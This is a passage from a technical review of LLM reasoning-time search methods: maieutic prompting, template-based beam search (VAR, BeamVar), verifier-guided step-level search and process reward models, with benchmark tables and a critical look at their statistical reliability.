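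Other weights apply to the links between statements, for instance that "Kirk is a character in Star Trek" counts against "Kirk is part of Star Wars". A standard solver then assigns true or false to every statement to maximize the total weight of the satisfied beliefs and links, a problem called weighted MAX-SAT.

Suppose there is one explanation on each side, with invented weights:

| Belief or link | Weight |
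|---|---|
| The explanation against (Kirk is in Star Trek) is true | 0.9 |
| If it is true, the original statement is false | 0.8 |
| The explanation in favour is true | 0.4 |
| If it is true, the original statement is true | 0.6 |

These cannot all hold. If the original statement is false, the smallest possible loss is 0.4, from giving up the belief in the explanation in favour. If it is true, the smallest possible loss is 0.8, from giving up the link from Star Trek. The solver therefore assigns false to both the original statement and the explanation that supported it.

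With text-davinci-001, maieutic prompting got 72.5% right on Com2Sense, a set of common-sense statements, and 85.2% on CREAK, a set of factual claims, while self-consistency got 61.4% and 70.5%, respectively. The comparison reflects more than the way each method chooses an answer, because in these runs Jung and colleagues also used a small separate model, instead of the language model's own probabilities, to judge which statements supported or contradicted each other. Extending maieutic prompting to dates or running totals would need a solver that handles numbers, and links between statements that can express more than support or contradiction.

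## What variable-level search gained on arithmetic, date and question-answering tasks

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tested templates and search together on eight benchmarks, with two models that are now old. They report that templates beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on seven of the eight, by up to ten percentage points. The best result for a task usually used both a template and search, so that figure combines their effects. On the model that answered enough questions for a fairly precise measurement, most of the gain came from the template. Search clearly helped on a different kind of task, in which the model must fill in a blank that depends on later text.

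### The set-up

The larger model, text-davinci-003, has 175 billion parameters. The OpenAI experiments cost about $4,000, so each combination of task and method got only 100 randomly chosen questions. The smaller model, Llama-2 Chat with 13 billion parameters, ran on a single GPU and answered 1,000 questions per task, or the whole benchmark if it had fewer. Judging by the published scores, AQuA had 251 questions and Date Understanding had 369. The prompts contained no worked examples, and every search in the main tests had a beam width of 2.

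Seven of the eight tasks are standard benchmarks. Five of these cover arithmetic, dates and question answering. The other two are Tracking Shuffled Objects, which asks who holds which object after a series of swaps, and Matrix Shapes, which asks for the dimensions of the result of several matrix operations. For these two, the researchers used the template that feeds in the problem one sentence at a time. They altered the eighth task, Information Essentiality, to make the order of the blanks matter.

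The experiments tried several decoding methods with each prompt. The chain-of-thought prompt is a small template with two blanks, the reasoning and the answer, so VAR and BeamVar can run on it too. Plain beam search ran separately inside each blank, without scoring the template as a whole. The total gain over greedy chain of thought can be split into two parts. The template's share is its accuracy under greedy decoding minus that of greedy chain of thought, and the search's share is whatever it adds to greedy decoding in the same template.

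### The template's share and the search's share

The table gives Llama-2's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Chain of thought, greedy | Template, greedy | Template, plain beam | Template, BeamVar | Template, VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.6 | 32.0 | 35.3 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 13.3 | 12.6 | 12.5 | 14.2 | 10.3 |
| Date Understanding | 59.1 | 63.4 | 59.1 | 65.6 | 64.2 |
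| AQuA | 29.1 | 23.9 | 28.3 | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 19.6 | 22.7 | 15.7 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| Matrix Shapes | 6.8 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.4 |

On GSM8K, the template added 4.4 points and BeamVar another 3.3. On Date Understanding, the template added 4.3 points and BeamVar another 2.2. Averaged over the seven tasks, the template added 4.0 points, BeamVar 0.8 and VAR 0.4, while plain beam search lowered the score by 0.3.

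The template's largest gain, on Matrix Shapes, only made up for a large drop in accuracy caused by free reasoning. Llama-2 got 22.7% right on that task when it had to answer immediately. On AQuA, the template lowered Llama-2's accuracy to near the 20% expected from guessing. The gain on StrategyQA is more convincing, because the model did about equally well with an immediate answer (56.4%) and with free reasoning, and the template beat both by more than seven points.

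Plain beam search inside the template searches each blank in isolation, so comparing it with BeamVar tests BeamVar's main idea, that scoring the whole template helps. Plain beam search scored higher than BeamVar on two of the seven tasks, lower on three and the same on two, including GSM8K. The largest gaps in either direction were its losses on Date Understanding (6.5 points) and Tracking Shuffled Objects (5.3 points), which is some evidence that scoring across blanks helps when a later blank depends closely on an earlier one. The results for plain beam search inside the template appear only in an appendix, not in the main results table.

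For text-davinci-003, the results are less orderly.

| Task | Chain of thought, greedy | Chain of thought, plain beam | Chain of thought, BeamVar | Template, greedy | Template, BeamVar | Template, VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56 | 58 | 64 | 57 | 53 | 59 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 43 | 44 | 49 | 45 | 48 | 38 |
| Date Understanding | 70 | 75 | 75 | 72 | 73 | 66 |
| AQuA | 37 | 37 | 35 | 40 | 47 | 35 |
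| StrategyQA | 71 | 72 | 67 | 69 | 77 | 66 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 62 | 47 | 52 | 64 | 62 | 66 |
| Matrix Shapes | 77 | 77 | 71 | 81 | 79 | 85 |

BeamVar inside the template raised AQuA from 40% to 47% and StrategyQA from 69% to 77%, but it lowered GSM8K from 57% to 53%, the opposite of what it did for Llama-2. The best GSM8K score, 64%, came from BeamVar with only the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. Plain beam search with that prompt lowered Tracking Shuffled Objects from 62% to 47%, the largest change from any search on the seven tasks. On average, the template added 1.7 points under greedy decoding. BeamVar inside the template added another 1.6, while VAR subtracted 1.9.

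Based on the responses, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues attribute the template's benefit to more consistent reasoning. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model's reasoning was sometimes plain text and sometimes a list of steps, seemingly at random. With the template, it had the same clear structure every time. This would also explain why greedy decoding is enough to get most of the benefit.

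### How much of this could be luck

Scores based on 100 questions are imprecise. The appendix gives a 95% confidence interval for every score, and for text-davinci-003 the intervals are up to 20 points wide. On AQuA, the interval is 30% to 50% for greedy decoding in the template and 37% to 57% for BeamVar. On StrategyQA, the intervals are 59% to 78% and 68% to 85%, respectively. Across the seven tasks, the interval for every search result overlaps with the interval for greedy decoding on the same prompt.

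Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real, so the largest difference is worth testing directly. If each method got its own random sample of questions, a gap as large as the one between 62% and 47% would arise by luck about 3% of the time. But the seven tasks contain 35 comparisons between a search and greedy decoding, so we should expect one or two gaps that unlikely by luck alone. This result doesn't establish that plain beam search harms object tracking, although Llama-2 showed a similar drop inside the template.

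The Llama-2 intervals are narrower, about six points wide on GSM8K, so more of the differences are clear. On that task, BeamVar in the template clearly beat greedy chain of thought, with intervals of 32.3% to 38.4% and 24.8% to 30.5%. The interval for greedy decoding in the template, 29.1% to 35.0%, overlaps with both, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from the template and how much from the search. On StrategyQA, the template gave a clear gain even with greedy decoding. A search differed clearly from greedy decoding in only two of 42 comparisons. VAR raised the score on Matrix Shapes with the chain-of-thought prompt from 6.8% to 19.1%, which was still below the score for answering immediately, and plain beam search lowered the score on Tracking Shuffled Objects in the template from 22.7% to 15.7%.

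If the methods answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would detect smaller differences than these intervals can.

Picking the best method after seeing the scores makes the gains look larger. Suppose greedy decoding, BeamVar and VAR all have a true accuracy of 60% with the template. If each were tested on a separate sample of 100 questions, the best of the three would score about four points above 60% on average. The best template result for text-davinci-003 beat greedy chain of thought by an average of 5.6 points, and much of that lead could come from picking the best of three scores.

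Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reran Matrix Shapes, the task on which VAR gave text-davinci-003 its highest score, with 1,000 questions.

| Questions | Chain of thought, greedy | Template, greedy | Template, VAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77 | 81 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

VAR's advantage over greedy decoding fell from 4 points to 0.3, while the template's advantage over chain of thought barely changed. The paper says that cost prevented repeating the other OpenAI experiments at this size, and it expects similar results there. If that is right, most of the search gains in the text-davinci-003 table would also shrink.

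They also suggest that VAR suits templates that feed in a problem sentence by sentence and that BeamVar suits the others. The suggestion about VAR has little support. With 1,000 questions, VAR's gain over greedy decoding on the two sentence-by-sentence tasks is 0.7 and −0.1 points for Llama-2 and 0.3 for text-davinci-003. The suggestion about BeamVar has slightly more support, because on both models BeamVar gained on Date Understanding, AQuA and Multistep Arithmetic and lost on the two sentence-by-sentence tasks. The differences are small, but this pattern would not often arise by chance.

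### Worked examples and voting as rivals

Adding worked examples to the prompt and taking a vote among independent samples are two simpler ways to use extra computation. The appendices cover both for text-davinci-003, again with 100 questions per task.

With two worked examples in the prompt, VAR gained nothing on any of the four tasks they tried.

| Task | Chain of thought, greedy | Template, greedy | Template, VAR |
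|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 45 | 46 | 44 |
| StrategyQA | 74 | 78 | 78 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 46 | 57 | 57 |
| Matrix Shapes | 76 | 81 | 77 |

The template still helped by 1 to 11 points under greedy decoding. The examples alone raised chain-of-thought accuracy on AQuA from 37% to 45%, nearly as high as the best search result without examples, but lowered it on Tracking Shuffled Objects from 62% to 46%. The researchers suspect that unrelated information in the examples caused the drop.

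The two main results tables leave out self-consistency voting. An appendix includes a comparison for text-davinci-003, but there is none for Llama-2. A vote among two samples scored below greedy chain of thought on six of the seven tasks and matched it on GSM8K. This is unsurprising, because a vote of two is about as accurate as a single random sample. If the two samples agree, either one would have given the same answer, and if they disagree, there is no majority.

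With four samples, voting beat greedy chain of thought on GSM8K (66% to 56%), Multistep Arithmetic (47% to 43%) and Date Understanding (72% to 70%), but scored lower on the other tasks. On GSM8K, it also beat every search result, the best of which was 64%. On the other six tasks, the best search result was 2 to 23 points higher than voting. This comparison favours search, because it uses only one voting method but picks the best of several combinations of prompt and search for each task. Four samples is also fewer than the five or ten that Wang and colleagues recommended when they introduced the voting method.

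Results from text-curie-001, a much smaller OpenAI model, don't support VAR either. The model scored close to chance on the multiple-choice tasks, and VAR did worse than greedy decoding in the template on three of the four tasks, including AQuA, where it scored 17% compared with 27% for greedy decoding.

### Blanks that depend on later text

Searching over a whole template should help most when a blank comes before the text that determines its value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues built or chose several tasks with this property, and the differences on those tasks are much larger.

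#### Information Essentiality

The original version of this BIG-bench task gives the model a question and two statements, and the model has to decide which statements are needed to answer the question. In one example, the question is whether Cole is over 6 feet tall. The first statement is that Cole is under 7 feet tall, and the second is that every player on Cole's basketball team is over 6'1''. The second statement alone is enough to answer the question.

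The altered template gives the first statement, asks the model to fill in whether it is sufficient, and only then gives the question. Greedy decoding therefore has to fill in its answer before the question appears. With text-davinci-003, greedy decoding got 1% right, VAR 6%, plain beam search 15% and BeamVar 25%. The intervals for greedy decoding (0% to 5%) and BeamVar (17% to 35%) are far apart, so BeamVar's gain over greedy decoding is unlikely to be due to chance.

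It is still a poor result. The answer has six allowed values, so random guessing would get about 17%. Greedy decoding did far worse than random guessing, probably because it filled the first blank in the same unhelpful way almost every time, and the later blanks followed from it. BeamVar mostly removed this bias. VAR had more trouble, perhaps because the first blank has only three allowed phrases, so two random draws can easily be the same. For Llama-2, the scores correspond to 6 correct answers out of 68 with greedy decoding and 9 with each of the three searches, a gap too small to be evidence of a difference.

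#### Number puzzles

The puzzles are three-by-three grids that must contain each number from 1 to 9 once, with one to six cells left empty. The model fills the empty cells in reading order, so it may write a number that the template already has in a later cell. The contradiction is easy to detect once that later number appears, and the search can then drop the hypothesis. These searches were wider than in the main tests, with a width of 5 for BeamVar and 3 for VAR.

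| Model | Greedy | VAR | BeamVar | Greedy, reordered template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 15 | 62 | 66 | 98 |
| text-curie-001 | 5 | 33 | 38 | 9 |

The figures are puzzles solved out of 100. For the large model, search more than quadrupled the score, but a template that gave the fixed numbers first did far better without search. For the small model, reordering raised the score from 5 to only 9, while BeamVar reached 38. The small model may have been unable to work out which numbers were missing even when it saw all the fixed ones first, yet still assigned lower probabilities when a number appeared twice. If so, a search can use knowledge that a model fails to apply when it writes its answer directly.

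#### Dungeons and text adventures

In Dungeon Escape, the model moves through a random dungeon of eight to ten rooms and has to find the exit within ten steps. The shortest route averages 2.3 steps. Each room's description depends on the model's previous choice, so nobody can reorder the template in advance. In TextWorld, a more complicated text adventure, the model types commands to complete a quest.

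| Game | Model | Greedy | VAR | BeamVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon Escape | text-davinci-003 | 93 of 100, 4.14 steps | 96, 3.42 steps | 100, 2.75 steps |
| Dungeon Escape | text-curie-001 | 38 of 100, 4.0 steps | 46, 2.30 steps | 76, 2.94 steps |
| TextWorld | text-davinci-003 | 24 of 32, 11.21 steps | 24, 9.56 steps | 27, 9.37 steps |

BeamVar doubled the small model's success rate in the dungeons. The large model already escaped from most of them, and BeamVar mainly shortened its routes. In TextWorld, success differed by three games out of 32.

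The step counts favor the searches, though. A greedy player that takes a wrong turn has to walk back, and its count includes every step. A search explores several rooms in parallel, each in its own copy of the game, and its reported count seems to be the length of the route it returned. It may have visited more rooms in total than the greedy player did. In a simulator, this only takes more computation. When actions have real consequences, such as sending an email or moving money, the search can't try them in separate copies, so the method would not work in this form.

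### What a correct answer can hide

All of these results count only final answers, which can misrepresent what the model can do. On the question about the date ten days ago, the scoring did not reflect whether the model could do date arithmetic. The chain-of-thought response counted as correct despite its faulty arithmetic, and the template response counted as wrong after its first thought and its conclusion both broke off at "Sept."

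The other responses in the appendix contain similar cases. The template response gave the correct answer, 14, to an AQuA question about dividing 28 white and 98 red tulips into identical bouquets. Its explanation was that one could make seven bouquets with 4 white and 14 red tulips and another seven with 14 white and 4 red. Those bouquets are not all identical, and they would need 126 white tulips.

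One Tracking Shuffled Objects question asks only what Alice holds at the end. The chain-of-thought response correctly had Alice holding the black ball, but it also had Claire holding the black ball and was right about only two of the five people. The template response was right about four. Both responses got full marks. If this example is typical, the template improves the intermediate values, which a variable-level search chooses between, more than the accuracy figures show.

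Accuracy also does not distinguish a nearly correct response from a completely wrong one. In the printed template response for Multistep Arithmetic, the first four lines each compute part of the expression.

| Part of the expression | Model's value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| First product | 0 | 80 |
| Second product | −288 | −264 |
| Difference | 20 | 27 |
| Third product | 224 | 308 |

The model then combined these incorrectly, writing −252 when 0 + 288 + 20 − 224 is 84. The correct final answer is 63. A search of width 2 would need to have the right value among its candidates at all of these steps and keep it each time. This may be why no method got Llama-2 above 14.2% on the task.

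Correct answers reached by luck should be rarest on tasks without a list of options, such as GSM8K, so the GSM8K results are probably the most reliable guide to whether the reasoning improved.

### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Most of these benchmarks are too easy for current models. Date Understanding, Multistep Arithmetic and Tracking Shuffled Objects belong to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 BIG-bench tasks. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, report that the best models had scored above 90% on it and that reports on new models increasingly left it out. They also describe it as a weak test of reasoning, because eight of the tasks have only two possible answers and some questions have shortcuts.

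The evidence on saturation is mixed. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found 29 of 60 benchmarks highly saturated, but they list BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated. The two teams measure different things. Akhtar's team calls a benchmark saturated when the scores of its top five models are too close to tell apart, whether those scores are high or low, so a benchmark whose top five models score between 90% and 97% can still count as unsaturated. Akhtar's team also relied on public leaderboards, many of which leave out recent models.

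Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. Three of the replacements correspond to tasks in the template experiments.

- Time Arithmetic replaces Date Understanding. A typical problem has two date questions whose answers, X and Y, supply numbers for a third.
- The new Multistep Arithmetic defines unfamiliar operations in the question and then asks for the value of long expressions that use them.
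- The new Shuffled Objects has a long series of swaps, some of which the question names and later repeats by name.

The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models that Kazemi and colleagues tested in early 2025.

| Model | Time Arithmetic | Multistep Arithmetic | Shuffled Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 5.5 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 46.5 | 6.0 |
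| o3-mini (high) | 76.5 | 73.0 | 49.5 |

The last two are reasoning models, and their lead over GPT-4o on the two arithmetic tasks is far larger than any gain from a template or a search on the seven standard benchmarks. DeepSeek R1 scored 6.0% on Shuffled Objects, below the 14.3% for random answers. According to Kazemi and colleagues, scores below chance mostly come from models that reached their output limit or broke down before giving an answer.

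Scores have risen quickly since. In early 2025, o3-mini averaged 54.2% over all 23 tasks. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, an open model from 2026, lists 74.4%, compared with 19.3% for its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, about the size of the Llama-2 model in the template experiments, scores 53.0%.

Smaller or older open models still score low on the benchmark. The best of the models with about 7 billion parameters in *ReSyn* (2026) reached 14.29%, and an ordinary instruction-tuned model did worse than a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each task. Search could therefore still help models of the size that most search experiments use.

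*What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) gives an idea of how much a model could gain from choosing better among its attempts. Llama-3.1 8B got 7.9% of the BIG-Bench Extra Hard problems right with one attempt, but got 21.0% right at least once in eight attempts. For Llama-3.3 70B, the figures were 20.3% and 31.3%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, they were 19.1% and 20.8%, a possible gain of less than two points. The scoring program could not extract an answer from 58.3% of that model's responses. A template that limits the reasoning and then forces an answer line might help it more than any search, though nobody appears to have tried this.

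General measures of ability show the same gap. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) places models from several years on a single scale of maths ability, with Llama-2 13B Chat at −4.23, the original GPT-4 from 2023 at −1.85, and the largest Qwen3.5 model from 2026 at about 1.6. GPT-4 is further from Qwen3.5 than from Llama-2.

### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the comparison of templates with and without search on newer models. This may be partly because beam search has become less common. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* describes it as largely abandoned in conversational and creative systems by 2026.

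The study closest to a replication tested token-level beam search without a template. *Unleashing the True Potential of LLMs* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared it with greedy decoding on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and 180 MultiArith problems, asking instruction-tuned models for a written solution. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Greedy, GSM8K | Beam, GSM8K | Greedy, MultiArith | Beam, MultiArith |
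|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 24.3 | 26.1 | 68.3 | 73.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 33.0 | 36.6 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3 1B | 28.6 | 26.8 | 42.8 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 3B | 78.2 | 79.6 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.1 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.2 | 85.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Beam search raised GSM8K scores by 0.9 to 3.6 points for five models and lowered the sixth model's score by 1.8. The 3.6-point gain for Llama-2 13B is close to the 3.3 points that search added inside the template for the same model, which makes it more plausible that the earlier gain was real and had little to do with templates. Most of the individual differences could be due to chance, but five of the six models gained and no MultiArith score fell, which suggests a small real benefit.

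Changing the model affects accuracy far more than changing the decoding method. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 3B gets 84.2% of GSM8K right, while text-davinci-003 gets 56% with greedy chain of thought, despite having more than fifty times as many parameters. The prompts differ too little to explain the 28-point gap.

In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), greedy decoding was more accurate than beam search on questions about images and used less computation. It also beat the best random sampling method by more than the margin of error in 24 of 27 settings. Many such questions have short factual answers, so a search has few intermediate values to choose between.

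*Sketch-and-Verify* (2026) applies the same idea to programming by having a model repeatedly fill the gaps in the outline of a Python function. Every third prompt includes the previous attempt and asks for a different one that is still correct. VAR has no such step, and its two samples for a short blank are often identical, so a similar instruction might make its small beam more useful.

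## Searching step by step with a separate judge of correctness

Step-level beam search extends each hypothesis by one reasoning step at a time, such as a sentence or a line of code. Unlike variable-level search, it doesn't need a template. Variable-level search ranks values by the probability the model gives the text, while step-level search usually chooses which hypotheses to keep with the help of a judge, a scorer that estimates whether the reasoning is correct. Whether step-level search is worth running depends largely on the quality of the judge, and with a poor judge the search often does no better than a vote among independent samples.

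### Steps, samples and pruning

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe the usual procedure, which keeps b hypotheses and considers K candidates in each round.

1. Sample K first steps from the model.
2. Score every partial trace.
3. Keep the b traces with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. Sample K/b next steps for each survivor, which gives K candidates again.
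5. Return to step 2 until all b hypotheses have reached an answer.

With K = 32 and b = 4, each survivor gets eight possible next steps. The program has to sample them because there are too many possible next sentences to list. VAR works in much the same way, with the blanks of the template as its steps.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) points out that two simpler methods are special cases of this search. If each hypothesis gets only one continuation, the search never drops a hypothesis and becomes best-of-N, which samples N complete traces and picks the one the judge scores highest. With a beam width of one, it becomes greedy decoding by whole steps.

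Researchers define a step in different ways. When the model writes a program, a step is usually one line of code. For ordinary text, a prompt can tell the model to begin each sentence with a marker such as "Step". *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) lets the model write up to 256 tokens before each round of scoring. The traces of reasoning models are harder to divide. Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, found that line breaks split these traces into fragments with little meaning, and that words like "wait" appear at very different rates in different models. They started the model's reasoning with a step heading, so that it continued under headings of its own.

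#### Why the model's probability is not enough

A search can rank steps by the model's probability alone. *PATHFINDER* (Golovneva, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) did this with LLaMA-7B, pruning by length-normalised log-probability and rejecting steps that repeated or contradicted earlier text. It then chose the finished trace that shared the most three-word phrases with the others. This scored 11.3% on GSM8K and 59.0% on StrategyQA, compared with 11.0% and 61.1% for greedy decoding. A vote over 16 samples scored higher on both, at 15.3% and 64.8%.

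He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason for such results. Their guarantee for beam search requires that, at every length, the beginning of the right trace be more probable than any other beginning of that length. They also construct a case that doesn't meet this condition, in which a beam of width one drops the right trace at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. The date example fails the condition at the first step, where the wrong date has probability 0.55 and the right one 0.45.

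Sampling adds a second problem when the program estimates probabilities from the samples. A continuation with a true probability of one in ten million that turns up once in 100 samples gets an estimated probability of 1%. Enough of these overestimates can push the right continuation out of the beam. He and colleagues show that if the right continuation has a probability of 1/C, with C at least 50, a search that draws fewer than C²/16 samples per hypothesis can lose the right answer at least half the time. For C = 50, this is about 156 samples. If the program drops candidates with a low estimated probability before ranking, the number of samples needed grows only roughly in proportion to C. Their worst case requires far more than 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible continuations. No model's vocabulary is that large, but there are that many possible sentences, so the problem seems more relevant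 to search over steps than over tokens.

A judge supplies information that the probability lacks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a general form of the combined score, in which V is the judge's estimate and λ sets its weight:

score = log p(steps so far | x) + λ × V(steps so far)

It relates this to Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method that prompts the model to rate its own partial solutions.

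### Asking the model about its own step

Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, used the same model as both writer and judge. After each step sᵗ, a second prompt with worked examples of evaluation asks the model a multiple-choice question about whether the step is correct. The judge's score C(sᵗ) is the probability the model gives to option A, which stands for "correct". The score of a trace with T steps is

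E(s¹ … sᵀ) = Πₜ P(sᵗ | x, s¹ … sᵗ⁻¹)^λ × C(sᵗ)^(1−λ)

where P is the ordinary probability of the step. They set λ to 0.5, which gives the two factors equal weight. In the date example, suppose the judge gives 0.2 to "today is 1 September" and 0.8 to "today is 8 September". The scores are √(0.55 × 0.2) = 0.33 and √(0.45 × 0.8) = 0.60, so the right date now leads.

The search then chooses survivors partly at random. Each of the k hypotheses gets n sampled continuations, and the program draws k of the nk candidates without replacement, with probability

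P(keep s¹ … sᵗ) ∝ exp(E(s¹ … sᵗ) / τ)

As τ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary beam search. If only one of the two dates can be kept, the search keeps the right one about 94% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 63% at τ = 0.5. Randomness keeps the traces varied, which helps a final vote, but it lowers accuracy when the search returns a single trace.

The program multiplies τ by a constant α after each step, and α = 0.5 worked well. Judging by the formula, one reason to lower τ is that E, like a trace's probability, shrinks as the trace grows, and so do the gaps between scores. Late in a trace, two hypotheses might score 0.03 and 0.01. At τ = 0.1, the program would pick the better one only 55% of the time, although its score is three times as high.

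#### Accuracy and cost

The main experiments used Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. It wrote Python programs for every task in this table except StrategyQA, where it reasoned in text. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | One trace, no search | One trace, search | Vote, no search | Vote, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 85.5 |
| AQuA | 54.1 | 55.9 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
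| StrategyQA | 73.2 | 77.2 | – | – |
| Date Understanding | 76.2 | 78.6 | – | – |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 6.34%, 9.56% and 5.46% on GSM8K, AQuA and StrategyQA. These are relative increases, equal to 5.1, 5.6 and 4.0 percentage points.

The search used a very large number of tokens because it drew 16 continuations per hypothesis. On GSM8K, the version with a vote used 550,000 tokens per question, about 74 times as many as voting without search. The version that returned one trace used 27,700 tokens and reached 80.2% accuracy, while voting without search reached 80.4% with 7,400 tokens.

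The comparison at equal compute is therefore more informative. Xie and colleagues ran it on Llama-2 13B with two continuations per hypothesis, and included the text the judge read in the compute total.

| Benchmark | Vote, accuracy | Vote, tokens | Search, accuracy | Search, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.8% | 13,900 | 46.1% | 12,600 |
| AQuA | 30.7% | 6,600 | 31.5% | 6,000 |
| StrategyQA | 71.0% | 2,700 | 70.6% | 2,600 |

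The search did better on all five arithmetic benchmarks tested and slightly worse on both common-sense ones. Solution length partly explains the difference. With Codex, the gain on GSM8K was 5.5 points for solutions of fewer than seven steps and 9.8 points for those of nine or more. On StrategyQA, the gain was less than half a point for traces of fewer than five steps and 3.4 points for longer ones.

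The judge also separated right from wrong solutions much better in arithmetic than in common-sense questions. One common-sense question was whether the goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite. The intended answer is yes, because Freya was a goddess of war, love and fertility. The model wrote that Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek, so the answer is no. The judge gave these steps high scores because each one is plausible. By contrast, a poorly chosen variable name was enough to lower the score of a correct program about yarn.

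Both halves of the score seem to matter. Using only one of them lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 80.2% to 74.5% in one run and 77.1% in the other. The paper's labels for these two runs contradict its formula, so it is unclear which half matters more. A weak model is also a weak judge of correctness. When Golovneva and colleagues tried the method on LLaMA-7B with two beams and four samples per step, it took over four days and scored 9.5% on GSM8K and 58.3% on StrategyQA, below greedy decoding on both.

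### Checking that a step follows from its premises

*Deductive Beam Search* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores reasoning steps with a small separate model instead of having the language model evaluate its own steps. The separate model is DeBERTa-v3-large, which researchers commonly use to judge whether one text implies another. It takes the question, the earlier steps and a candidate step, and outputs a score for how well the candidate follows from the rest. The search multiplies the scores of all the steps in a trace, so one bad step continues to count against everything built on it, and it ignores the language model's probability when it prunes.

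Training such a judge requires examples of bad steps, which the researchers made automatically. In one of their problems, Randy spends $10 on lunch and then a quarter of the remaining money on a $5 ice cream, and the question asks how much there was at the start. The correct next step is that 5 × 4 = 20 dollars were left after lunch. They produced three kinds of bad step:

- A grounding error swaps in a wrong number, as in 10 × 4 = 40.
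- A logic error uses a later step too early, as in "At first, Randy had 20 + 10 = 30 dollars". The sum is right, but nothing so far has established the 20.
- An irrelevant step comes from a different problem, here one about cookies.

Training pushes the score of the correct step above each bad one by a margin. In a second stage, Llama-2 7B generated ten candidate steps for each context, the first version of the judge ranked them, and the researchers used the step just after the steepest drop in score as a new bad example. This made the training data more like the mistakes models make, but it relied on the first judge to find them.

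The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | Deductive Beam Search | Vote | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | GSM8K | 22.0 | 31.2 | 28.1 | 32.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | StrategyQA | 64.0 | 66.4 | 65.6 | 67.6 |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 41.7 | 58.3 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
| Llama-2 70B | StrategyQA | 69.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | GSM8K | 68.8 | 75.9 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
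| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | StrategyQA | 65.4 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 69.8 |

The search improves greatly on greedy decoding on GSM8K, with a judge that is tiny compared with the models it guides. The search alone beat voting with Llama-2 7B, but lost to it by about five to six points on GSM8K with the two stronger models. Adding the search to voting raised the average over five arithmetic benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.9 points. On AQuA, it raised gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's voting score from 20.2% to 28.8%. The AQuA scores are much lower than in other experiments, probably because the researchers compared the model's answer with the true value instead of a lettered option.

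### Process reward models

A process reward model goes further than a check of logical consequence, because its training labels can also reflect whether a step makes progress.

#### Labels from people

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI paid people to label each step of model-written maths solutions as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is reasonable and correct, and any computation in it is easy to check. A positive step meets the same conditions and also moves towards the solution. All other steps are negative. The labellers knew the final answer but saw no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route. In the first phase, each solution continued from a step the labellers had approved, and it often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded sensible but led nowhere. A search whose judge checks only correctness could get stuck in the same way.

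In the second phase, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. This phase produced about 95% of the data, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025). The current judge ranked several solutions to each problem, and people labelled the most convincing wrong ones. The final dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a scheme that takes less labelling work, in which annotators mark only the first significant error. Every step before it counts as correct and every step after it as incorrect, even if a later step is fine in itself.

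#### Labels from finishing the solution

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) avoids human labelling. It cuts a solution after each step, has a model finish it N = 8 times from that point, and compares the results with the known answer. There are two ways to turn this into a label:

soft label = (completions that reach the right answer) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

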